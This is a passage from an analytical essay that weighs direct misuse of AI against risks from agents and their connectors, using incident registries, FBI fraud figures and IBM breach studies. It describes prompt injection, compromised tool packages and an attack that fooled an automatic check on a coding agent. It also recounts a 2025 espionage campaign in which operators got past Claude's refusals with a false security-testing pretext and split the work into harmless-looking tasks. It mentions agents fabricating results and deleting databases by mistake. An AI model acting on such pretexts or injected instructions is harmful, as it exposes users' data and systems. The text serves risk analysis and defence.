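Many organisations also install the same connectors and code packages, so an attacker who compromises one of these can get into every organisation that uses it. In March 2026 someone compromised LiteLLM, a package that developers use to connect their programs to language models. Willison noted that a new safety feature in Anthropic's coding agent would not have protected against that kind of attack, because it let the agent install a project's listed packages without asking.

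Attacks on software suppliers are older than language models, so only part of this harm is new. Agents give a bad component a second way to do damage. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a compromised tool can run malicious code and can also inject instructions, because whatever it returns goes into the model's context. A security team that inspects the tool's code could miss the injected instructions. The tool's description can also mislead the agent, which relies on it to decide when to use the tool.

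### Why refusing harmful requests is not enough

The safeguards that companies build against direct misuse do little against hijacking. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but forwarding an email is an ordinary request that users make every day. It becomes harmful when an attacker, rather than the user, wants it done. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker may not need a jailbreak if the injected text asks for something the model would normally do.

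Willison thinks developers often miss this because they confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A developer who only uses a model can reasonably regard jailbreaking as someone else's problem if the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker by giving out a dangerous recipe. But prompt injection can cause the developer's own customers to lose their data, which makes it the developer's problem too.

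Companies also train models to resist injection, and it seems to be working. Willison acknowledged in June 2026 that such attacks had become much harder, after 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of a test assistant by email had all failed. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automatic check would oversee its coding agent's actions by default for most subscribers. In a piece with the same title, Willison (2026) reported that all 720 injection attempts had failed in a test that Anthropic commissioned, and said he would like more independent confirmation. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same feature that worked 80% of the time. The agent ran an ordinary-looking program without detecting that a downloaded file had changed what the program did. This was not strictly a prompt injection, because the agent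 never followed an attacker's instructions.

Willison objects that a defense that stops 99% of attacks is still inadequate for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that work. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The objection is fair when attackers can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, but weaker when the provider detects failed attempts and blocks the sender.

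### Whether risk grows with the number of connectors

Similar arithmetic lies behind the claim that every added connector makes an agent riskier. Suppose that each connector has a 2% chance of compromise over a year, and that the chances are independent. The chance that a particular connector stays safe is 0.98, and the chance that all ten stay safe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

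1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Five connectors would give about 10%, and fifty about 64%. The 2% is only an illustration, and a compromise need not lead to any loss.

Independence is doubtful for two reasons, which have opposing effects on the risk. The first is that connectors can share a weakness. If all ten relied on the same code package, and that package were the only thing that could fail, the chance of any compromise would stay at 2%, but all ten connectors would fail together. The expected number of compromised connectors is 0.2 whether they fail independently or together. Shared components therefore make a compromise less likely for a given user but much more severe, and it affects many users on the same day.

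The second reason is that connectors can be dangerous in combination even when none has been compromised, as with the file reader and the email sender. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe it as a central research challenge that a system of safe components can become unsafe when a model chains them together. Ten connectors form 45 pairs, and a calculation that treats each connector separately omits every pair.

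A widely reported study of more than 280 MCP servers, by Golan Yosef of the security firm Pynt, put the risk far higher. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, Yosef rated 9% of the servers as high-risk on their own and estimated that a combination of ten had a 92% chance of being vulnerable, but did not disclose how he reached the estimates. Ten independent risks of 9% would give a combined risk of only 61%. Dangerous combinations of servers might account for the difference, but nobody else can check this without the formula. The study supports the view that combinations matter, but the 92% should not be used as a measurement.

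### The shortage of known victims

Nearly all of this evidence shows what attackers could do rather than harm they have caused. Willison himself told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". By then, criminals were already using deepfakes to steal millions. If injection is so easy and agents are so common, one might expect more victims.

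People who consider agents the larger risk reply that adoption came before security, and that the losses will follow. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, reports that Anthropic designed MCP only to connect Claude's desktop app to local files and simple tools. Developers then used it to connect almost anything. The system for checking who was allowed access came later, and many servers were slow to adopt it.

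David C fears that prompt injection will follow the pattern of SQL injection. He recalls that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s but that attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* reports his employer's warning that breaches from prompt injection could exceed those of the 2010s. A similar delay would put the peak for prompt injection in the 2030s. However, programmers had a reliable fix for SQL injection and were slow to use it, whereas AI companies have no complete fix for prompt injection but are already working hard on partial ones. It is hard to know which situation produces more victims.

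Victims also may not know what happened to them, because a hijacked agent's logs can look normal. Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian told Olvera that a large firm whose employees all use AI through MCP would find it extremely hard to trace who was responsible for what. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites an analysis by Clutch Security in which 95% of MCP deployments ran on employees' computers where security tools could not detect them.

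With such poor visibility, some harm may have gone unrecorded, but that does not show that the harm is large, because the records would look much the same if attacks were rare. This will be easier to test as companies start to log what their agents do. If hidden losses are common, the number of known victims should then rise faster than the number of agents. Direct misuse has hidden victims too, so unreported harm does not by itself show which risk is larger.

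## The case against ranking the two

Some people who study these risks see little to rank. One group points out that attackers now use agents and tools themselves, so the two risks overlap. Another regards both as old security problems that AI has made faster. A more philosophical objection is that the harms differ too much in kind for any one unit to measure them all.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

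In the best-known case of overlap, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a group that Anthropic believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

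The operators chose the targets and built a program that split each operation into small tasks and gave them to Claude. Claude carried them out with ordinary security-testing software, which the operators had connected through MCP. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators claimed to be testing defences for a legitimate security company, and each task looked harmless on its own.

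Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In a shorter article with the same title, Anthropic put human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per operation. People decided, for instance, when to move from scouting to breaking in and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented them or reported passwords that did not work.

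In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese groups', and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American service that was likely to catch it, and suggested that it wanted attention.

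### How much the agent did by itself

Several researchers doubted the 80 to 90% figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the story plausible but probably overstated.

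Others objected that nobody could check Anthropic's account of the attacks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated.

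The harshest criticism came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him accusing Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta publishes open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both sides had a commercial interest in the argument.

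Klein did not think the campaign was "fully automatic or fully agentic". People had built the framework, which he considered the hardest part, and a person reviewed Claude's findings before it tested a target's defences. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic counted work done during the attacks. By that measure, an old-fashioned scanning program also does nearly all the work of a scan, though a person decides what to scan and why. The human share is larger if one counts decisions or includes the weeks or months someone may have spent building the framework. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore believable as a share of the labour during the attacks, but it is weak evidence that the agent was in charge.

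The argument from overlap doesn't depend on Claude's exact share of the work, because the operators relied on an agent with tools even if Claude did only half. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that the espionage group used 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk users had tried. The group stood out because its agent linked the techniques into a whole operation.

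### One campaign under two headings

The campaign counts as direct misuse if we sort cases by intent, but as ecosystem risk if we sort them by the component that made the harm possible. According to Anthropic, every phase of the attack needed a capable model, a loop and tools.

Researchers sort such cases differently. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, use "misuse" both for attackers who run their own agents and for those who hijack someone else's. Kumar and colleagues instead start from agents and treat misuse as one of eight ways an agent incident can begin.

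The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as four simple cases show:

| Case | Did any person intend harm? | Did the user intend harm? | Did the harm need an agent or tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has a chatbot write a phishing email | Yes: misuse | Yes: misuse | No: misuse |
| Spies direct a coding agent against their targets | Yes: misuse | Yes: misuse | Yes: ecosystem |
| Hidden text on a website makes a coding agent leak passwords | Yes: misuse | No: ecosystem | Yes: ecosystem |
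| A coding agent deletes a database by mistake | No: ecosystem | No: ecosystem | Yes: ecosystem |

Of the same four cases, three count as misuse under the rule about any person's intent, two under the rule about the user's intent, and one under the rule about components.

### Attacks that combine the two

Some attacks are even harder to separate, because a criminal commits one kind to commit the other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system disclosed the vendor's keys for paid access to several companies' models, and the criminal used them to continue attacking the vendor and others. The theft was ecosystem risk because the vendor had meant no harm, but the criminal's use of the keys was direct misuse. A follow-up campaign targeted about thirty AI companies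 in four days.

Anthropic also reports that the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Academic surveys describe a similar convergence. *LLM agents security duality* describes agents as both targets of attack and tools for it, with progress on either side putting pressure on the other. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places fake content and harmful actions on one continuum and notes that different levels of attack can occur together.

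Still, many cases clearly belong to one category. A pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is committing direct misuse, with no hijacked agent involved. In the other category, Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures without an adversary, although some of these involve physical machines rather than language models.

Even hackers who use an agent often seem to use it in a fairly traditional way, to write code more quickly. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, which seems to favour the overlap argument. But 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The sample covers one company's products and only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for hackers in general.

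A ranking can survive some overlap. Let M be the harm that is clearly misuse, E the harm that is clearly ecosystem risk, and B the harm that could count as either. Misuse is larger under every sorting rule if

M > E + B

and ecosystem risk is larger under every rule if E > M + B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 60, E is 25 and B is 15. Misuse then comes first even if all the disputed harm goes to the other side. If the figures are 45, 35 and 20, the answer depends on the rule. The overlap therefore matters only when B is at least as large as the gap between M and E. If attackers keep adopting agents, B will probably grow.

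### Old risks made faster

The argument from continuity is popular with companies that sell security products or AI services. In *AI isn't the threat, poor design is* (2026), Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at the security company Rapid7, describes an examination of working MCP servers. The servers mostly offered familiar abilities such as reading files, fetching web pages and querying databases. Their usual faults were also familiar: weak default settings, excessive permissions and careless handling of input. Servers that would run any code they received were rare.

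On this view, an agent mostly exposes permissions that were already too broad. An employee may have access to thousands of old files without knowing it, and never open them. *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* (Francis, 2026), an article written for the AI company Global Micro Solutions, warns that an agent quickly discovers how much its account allows. Cosgrove (2026) states the position bluntly in the title of an opinion piece, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who does not sell software, similarly endorses the advice to manage an agent like any other privileged user in *AI agents raise new cybersecurity and liability questions*.

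The same argument applies to criminals, whose methods mostly predate language models. Anthropic finds that AI has increased the scale and severity of data theft and the resale of access to companies' networks. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity professional quoted in The Stack, complained that many organisations still cannot enforce decent passwords or repair servers they know about, and that attackers ruin these organisations with simple scripts. A Cambridge study also advises against panic.

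A company that sells tools for managing permissions has a reason to describe agents as a permissions problem, but the description could still be right, and Mitrokotsa's doubts about the espionage campaign support part of it from outside the industry. The evidence for continuity is mixed, though. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fitted categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. But the catalogue had no category for an agent that runs a whole attack and changes course by itself, and using agents this way was what distinguished the most dangerous users. Beek also concedes that risk rises when an agent can chain tools together, though human attackers have long combined such abilities too.

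More importantly, two old risks can grow at different speeds. Suppose AI raises the yearly harm from fraud from 100 to 200, and the harm from excessive permissions from 10 to 50. Fraud still causes more harm and has added more, 100 against 40, but the harm from permissions has grown fivefold while fraud has only doubled. Although both risks are old, one can still rank them by total harm, added harm or growth. Because they are old, a company that has neglected its permissions can start fixing them without waiting for a theory of AI risk.

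### Harms without a common unit

A company that loses a customer database can add up its costs, but money doesn't measure the harm a sexualised deepfake does to its victim, even if she receives compensation. If no unit measures both kinds of harm, calling either total larger may seem meaningless.

The clearest version of this worry comes from law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights in one process. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by the legal scholar Karen Yeung whose title asks whether risks to fundamental rights can be "managed" alongside the others. Her question is about regulation, but the same difficulty arises when someone comparing misuse with agent risks adds up humiliation and financial loss.

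The objection that the two risks have no common unit also applies within each category. Direct misuse includes both bank fraud and sexualised deepfakes, and a hijacked agent might steal money or expose private messages. Anyone who refuses to compare misuse with ecosystem risk for this reason should also refuse to give a total for misuse alone. Few people are that strict. Courts, for example, award damages for humiliation as well as lost property, and legislators set penalties for both.

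Sometimes a rough comparison is enough. Sexualised deepfakes of 1,000 victims and the theft of one million customer records are equally harmful if the harm to one victim is as bad as the theft of 1,000 records. People who disagree about exactly how many stolen records equal one victim may still agree on the ranking, if their estimates are all far above 1,000 or all far below it. If their estimates fall on both sides of 1,000, more data about the incidents won't settle the ranking, because the dispute is about values.

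### The rankings that remain possible

Legislators and security managers have to set priorities even when they can't compare every harm. The AI Act places its most demanding duties to prevent misuse on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Organisations that deploy agents have lighter duties, although they choose the tools and permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned about this because these organisations may have the most control over an agent in use. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Legislators set priorities when they assign duties and deadlines in this way, whether or not they intend to rank the risks.

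But a company can set a budget without ranking the two by total harm. Suppose misuse costs it $10 million a year and harm from its agents costs $2 million. If another $100,000 would prevent either $150,000 of misuse or $400,000 of harm from agents, the company should spend it on the second, even though that is the smaller risk. Some measures also reduce both risks. Narrower permissions, for instance, restrict both a spy with a stolen password and a hijacked agent.

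These objections still allow narrower rankings that specify whose harm counts, over what period, in what unit and under which sorting rule. For a school, sexualised deepfakes may well be the larger risk this year by number of pupils harmed. For a hospital that has just given agents access to its patient records, the agents may be the larger risk by number of records exposed. A government responsible for both would have to decide how to weigh harmed pupils against exposed records, or keep separate lists.

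## What incident records and loss figures show

Harm already done is, in principle, the easiest of the four meanings of "largest" to measure, by comparing people's total losses from direct misuse with their total losses through agents and their tools. But different groups keep the records for different purposes. Security researchers catalogue what agents have done, the FBI collects complaints about internet crime, and IBM sponsors interviews with organisations that have suffered data breaches. Only IBM's study covers, for the same organisations, both attackers' use of AI and attacks on the organisations' own AI systems.

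### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

To build the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, many describing the same event. To find duplicates, they looked for matching identifiers, shared sources and similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging the duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a retrievable source and a quotation that establishes what happened. The researchers left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they could not retrieve a source.

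| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone saw an attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| An agent failed without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Someone responsibly disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The five cases of realised harm in the third and fourth rows are unusual. In one, people downloaded the researchers' release more than 30,000 times, and companies used it in their own code.

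Not all of these records concern language models. The registry includes 44 records of physical machines that do not use generative AI, and 43 of those involved realised harm. In other records, the AI system was only the target, or a person acted on its bad advice. A generative system itself acted in 336 records, and 81 of those involved realised harm: 44 attacks in the wild, 34 failures without an adversary and 3 cases from researchers' work. Agents' own mistakes therefore account for nearly as many harmful records as attackers do, although the case against agents rests mostly on prompt injection.

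The count of 81 harmful records in more than four years may understate the harm, because a single record can cover many victims and companies have little reason to announce that an agent has deleted their files.

### How researchers' publications change the percentages

It is tempting to read the 38% in the table as the chance that an agent incident hurts somebody. But the percentage depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. Suppose they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same outcomes. The 285 records of their work would become 570, and the 5 harmful ones would become 10. The other 202 records, 179 of them harmful, would stay as they are. The share with realised harm would then be

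(179 + 10) / (202 + 570) = 189 / 772 ≈ 24%

The share would fall from 38% to 24%. If researchers had published nothing, it would have been 179 out of 202, or 89%. In both cases, agents in ordinary use would be just as dangerous as they are now.

One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records of generative systems that acted themselves, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of this group that involved realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

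The same effect can make autonomy look more dangerous than the records justify. In those 336 records, 54% of the ones about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 8% of the ones about assistants that mostly respond to a user. But disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents, so the registry can't show that autonomy is dangerous, though it may be.

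### Why the registry cannot rank the two risks

The registry covers only the agent side of the comparison. Besides deepfakes, Kumar and colleagues leave out jailbreaks that only make a model produce objectionable text. A record must also involve something specific to agents, such as tools or delegated authority, so a case in which a fraudster copies a phishing email out of a chat window would not qualify. Counting the registry's records therefore cannot show whether direct misuse or agents do more harm.

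The agent figures also include direct misuse, because some of the 110 attacks and attempts in the wild were by people who deliberately used an agent to do harm. So not all of the 92 harmful records in that row are cases where an agent harmed its innocent user.

The registry also contains little information on how bad the harm was. Too few sources gave financial losses for the researchers to analyse them, and 390 of the 487 records have no information on whether a safeguard worked. The searches were in English. One person assigned or settled the initial labels. A second reviewer checked them all but could see the first person's decisions, so we don't know how often two people working separately would agree.

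Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They plan to let people have records corrected independently of the company, but that process was not running when they froze the data. The company benefits if agents look dangerous, but their decisions don't show an obvious slant in that direction. They classified EchoLeak as a demonstration even though the paper they cite for it calls it a "real-world exploit", and they repeatedly warn readers not to use their percentages as measures of risk. The company's influence is more likely to show in what they chose to collect, which is harder for an outsider to check.

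### General incident databases

Broader databases include deepfakes and other misuse alongside agents, which makes them look better suited to a ranking. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They count different things:

| Database | What it counts | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|
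| AI Incident Database | Incidents, each linked to public reports | Reports that its editors find and group |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The same incidents, with new labels for cause, type of risk and severity | The AI Incident Database |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, and hazards that have not yet hurt anyone | News stories that software groups together |

The MIT tracker relabels incidents from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Any incident the database's editors miss will also be missing from the tracker.

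The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. The AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy. The database's editors added another 148 between May and July 2026, but this does not imply almost 600 incidents for the year. Atherton (2026), who wrote the database's summary of those months, explains that some of the new entries concern old events that the editors had only just worked through, while others come from deliberate searches, including one concentrated collection of reports from Kosovo. Entries about a country or a type of harm can therefore rise sharply because an editor took an interest in it.

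In its summary of February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) reports that deepfake scams remained prominent and that a "pronounced cluster" of agent incidents had appeared. Both kinds of risk are evidently causing incidents, but these records are a limited guide to which is larger, because the categories overlap and a large cluster may reflect heavy press coverage. The editors also point out that scammers often reuse the same method in different countries, impersonating someone local people trust in each. A database that relied on English-language news would miss many of these cases.

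Some serious incidents fit neither side of the comparison. TechRound describes a count by the news site Cybernews, which found 37 incidents of violent or unsafe content in the database for 2025 and considered them the most severe category. In some, chatbots gave dangerous advice about self-harm. If the user was in distress and wanted help, that isn't direct misuse, nor is it ecosystem risk unless a tool or agent contributed. Dividing the whole database into misuse and agents would require assigning such cases to one side, which could affect the result.

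The OECD's monitor has a different problem, because it also records warnings. In one entry, the software classified UN warnings about advanced AI as a hazard because "no specific harm has yet materialized", according to an AI-generated explanation. Including hazards makes sense for officials who want to prevent harm, but a total that combines them with incidents cannot measure harm already done.

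The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. When total coverage is growing, a theme's share can fall even though the number of stories about it rises. If stories about deepfakes rose from 100 to 150 while all other stories rose from 900 to 1,800, for example, the deepfake share would fall from 10% to under 8%. The OECD also notes, on the page for its monitor, *AIM*, that incidents as a whole seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

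Attacks on agents are also hard for all these databases to record, because there is no agreed way to report them. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted experts from universities and industry about what such a report should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, its tools and how much autonomy it had. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, but it does not specify that the logs must include tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. If an attacker plants instructions gradually, the logs of the first steps could be deleted before the attack is over.

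Pustozerova and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the shortage of known victims. They found many academic papers on attacks against AI systems but relatively few documented attacks in real operations. Citing studies from 2023 and 2024, they argue that criminals overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers. Their explanation fits IBM's latest study, in which phishing was the most common way into a breached organisation for the fourth year running, according to Alston Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Alston & Bird. But the 2023 and 2024 studies predate the rapid spread of agents, and a compromised supplier can endanger agents too. Criminals may stop preferring older methods once enough agents have access to something valuable.

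### Fraud losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives an official dollar figure for misuse. People and businesses filed about 1,009,000 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
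|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

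In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. This category includes the deepfaked executives often seen in the news, but AI-related complaints account for only 1% of the losses businesses reported from it. Families reported losing just over $5 million to callers who pretended to be a relative in distress. Investment fraud makes up 71% of reported AI-related losses.

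The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. The FBI does not need to establish that the criminal used it. The total could therefore include people who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if the fraudster never used a language model. It would also miss people who spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot they believed was a person, so the total could be too high or too low.

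The FBI thinks the second error is large. Investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion in total, but complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of that, which the FBI treats as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most of these fraudsters had used no AI. If AI played a part in a quarter of all investment fraud losses, the AI-related total for that crime alone would be about $2.2 billion. Nobody can tell from the complaints whether that figure or $632 million is closer to the truth.

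The breakdown by crime is also incomplete, so the total is safer to use. The types that the FBI lists for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves almost 9,000 complaints without a listed type. About a quarter of all complaints in the report also fall outside the listed types, so the gap isn't specific to AI. The figures can't yet show a trend, because the FBI did not record the AI-related label in 2023 or 2024.

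Many victims never complain to anyone. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, features a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. It puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates that the true total exceeds $500 billion a year. The two figures may not cover the same places or crimes, so one cannot multiply the FBI's $893 million by thirty to estimate the true loss. But the gap suggests that official complaints cover only a small part of the money lost to scams.

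Loss figures also leave out the harm that matters most in some complaints. The FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with total losses of $9,866. Extortion and harassment together make up more than a tenth of AI-related complaints but only half a percent of the losses.

The FBI's figures are of little help in measuring harm from agents. The FBI has no crime type for a hijacked agent. Its AI label could cover one, but only 102 complaints of data breaches and malware mention AI, with losses of $5.6 million. The figures also leave out every failure without an adversary, such as an agent deleting its owner's database by mistake, because the owner has no crime to report.

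### Breaches in IBM's studies

IBM's annual data breach study comes closer to a fair comparison. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM sponsors and analyses them. The latest edition draws on interviews with people at 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, across 16 countries and regions. IBM (2026) said that attackers had used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and that more than 20% of organisations had reported a breach targeting their own AI models or applications.

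The two percentages have different denominators, so the slightly higher figure for attackers' use of AI does not show that it is the bigger problem. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study, the 25% is a share of organisations that experienced a malicious attack, while the 21% is a share of all breached organisations. Some breaches have no attacker, for instance when an employee exposes data by mistake. If m is the share of the 602 organisations that were attacked, attackers used AI against 25% × m of the whole sample, which exceeds 21% only if m is above 84%. If m were 60%, to take an invented figure, attackers would have used AI against 15% of the sample, and breaches of AI systems would be more common.

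IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covers 600 organisations, also allows a comparison of costs. Attackers used AI in 16% of the breaches, which cost $4.49 million on average, and 13% of organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, at an average of $4.46 million. That is 96 organisations with combined costs of about $431 million and 78 with about $348 million, so the total was about a quarter higher for the breaches in which attackers used AI. This is the most direct comparison of the two risks that any of these sources allows, and it doesn't show a large difference. It also assigns the whole cost of each breach to AI, and some organisations may be in both groups.

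The latest edition puts the average cost of an AI-driven attack at $6.04 million, compared with $5.03 million for malicious attacks without AI. This difference could arise because attackers use AI more often against organisations whose breaches are already expensive, even if AI adds nothing to the cost. Financial companies were among the most frequent targets of AI-driven attacks, and their breaches cost $6.29 million on average.

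IBM reports that AI-enabled breaches increased by 56% in a year, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. The earlier report describes the 16% as a share of breaches, but the new one describes the 25% as a share of malicious breaches. If the wording reflects a real difference, part of the increase comes from the smaller denominator. The study also recruits different organisations each year, which makes the figures harder to compare.

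### What counts as a breach of an AI system

Only some attacks on AI models and applications count as ecosystem risk. Organisations reported model inversion, for example, in which an attacker questions a model until its answers reveal its training data, and this can happen to a model with no tools. Other reported types are much closer to the worries about agents. In the latest study, 27% of the organisations with a breached AI system blamed compromised apps, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). That is about 34 organisations, or 6% of the sample. Another 27% blamed badly configured cloud services, an old problem that can affect any software.

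People who worry about agents discuss prompt injection more than any other attack. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives its average cost as $5.89 million, the highest for any type of attack on AI systems except model inversion. However, compromised connections and cloud settings were the two most common types, so no more than about 34 organisations can have reported prompt injection. In the 2025 study, 17% of organisations with a breached AI system reported it, or roughly 13. One expensive case can greatly change the average for such a small group. Still, real organisations believe they lost data this way, and such reports are rare in the public record.

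"Shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without permission) would change the comparison far more. Emerging Europe reports that security incidents involving it rose from 20% to 43% between the two studies. If all of these count as ecosystem risk, ecosystem risk exceeds attackers' use of AI by a wide margin. The employees usually mean no harm, which fits the definition. But an analyst who pastes customer records into a chatbot has leaked the data personally, and the leak need not involve an agent or connector. Counting every such case would make ecosystem risk look large by including ordinary carelessness. The studies don't separate leaks caused by tools from leaks caused by the people using them.

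### What interviews with breached organisations miss

All of these figures rely on what interviewees believed about AI's involvement. The interviewees were executives, technicians and managers who knew about the breach, and many may have had good evidence, but AI-written phishing emails carry no reliable mark of their origin. In the latest study, 11% could not tell whether a malicious attack had involved AI. Depending on how many of those cases did, the share is between 25% and 36%. In 2025, 8% were unsure whether their breach had involved an attack on an AI system.

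The "unsure" answer is useful because it keeps doubt separate from knowledge. A survey that asks whether an organisation has had a "confirmed or suspected" agent incident loses that distinction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% answer yes. The result would be the same whether 50% know of an incident and 10% suspect one, or 5% know of one and 55% have seen an agent do something odd. Without separate figures, such a survey measures how widespread the worry is and sets only an upper limit on the share of organisations with a confirmed incident.

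The Ponemon Institute's sample is not random, and its researchers believe it over-represents organisations with more mature security programmes. They did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differ from those that did. They estimate costs from interviews, not from financial records. For the 2025 study they excluded breaches of more than about 113,600 records, which leaves out the largest breaches, the ones that matter most for assessing the worst outcome. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the percentages don't measure how likely an organisation with agents is to suffer one.

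IBM sells products for controlling access and automating security, which are among the measures the study associates with lower costs. This gives IBM a reason to emphasise the dangers of AI, but it doesn't obviously favour either side of the comparison, since the company can sell protection both against attackers' deepfakes and for a customer's own AI.

### Why individuals and organisations report different risks

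The FBI's figures make misuse look much larger than agent risk, while IBM's make the two look similar. Much of the difference comes from whom each source covers. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the FBI's AI-related complaints and reported $352 million in losses, almost 40% of the total. A retired person can lose their life savings to a cloned voice or a fake investment adviser without having an AI system for an attacker to hijack. A company faces both risks, because criminals can deceive its staff and also attack its software.

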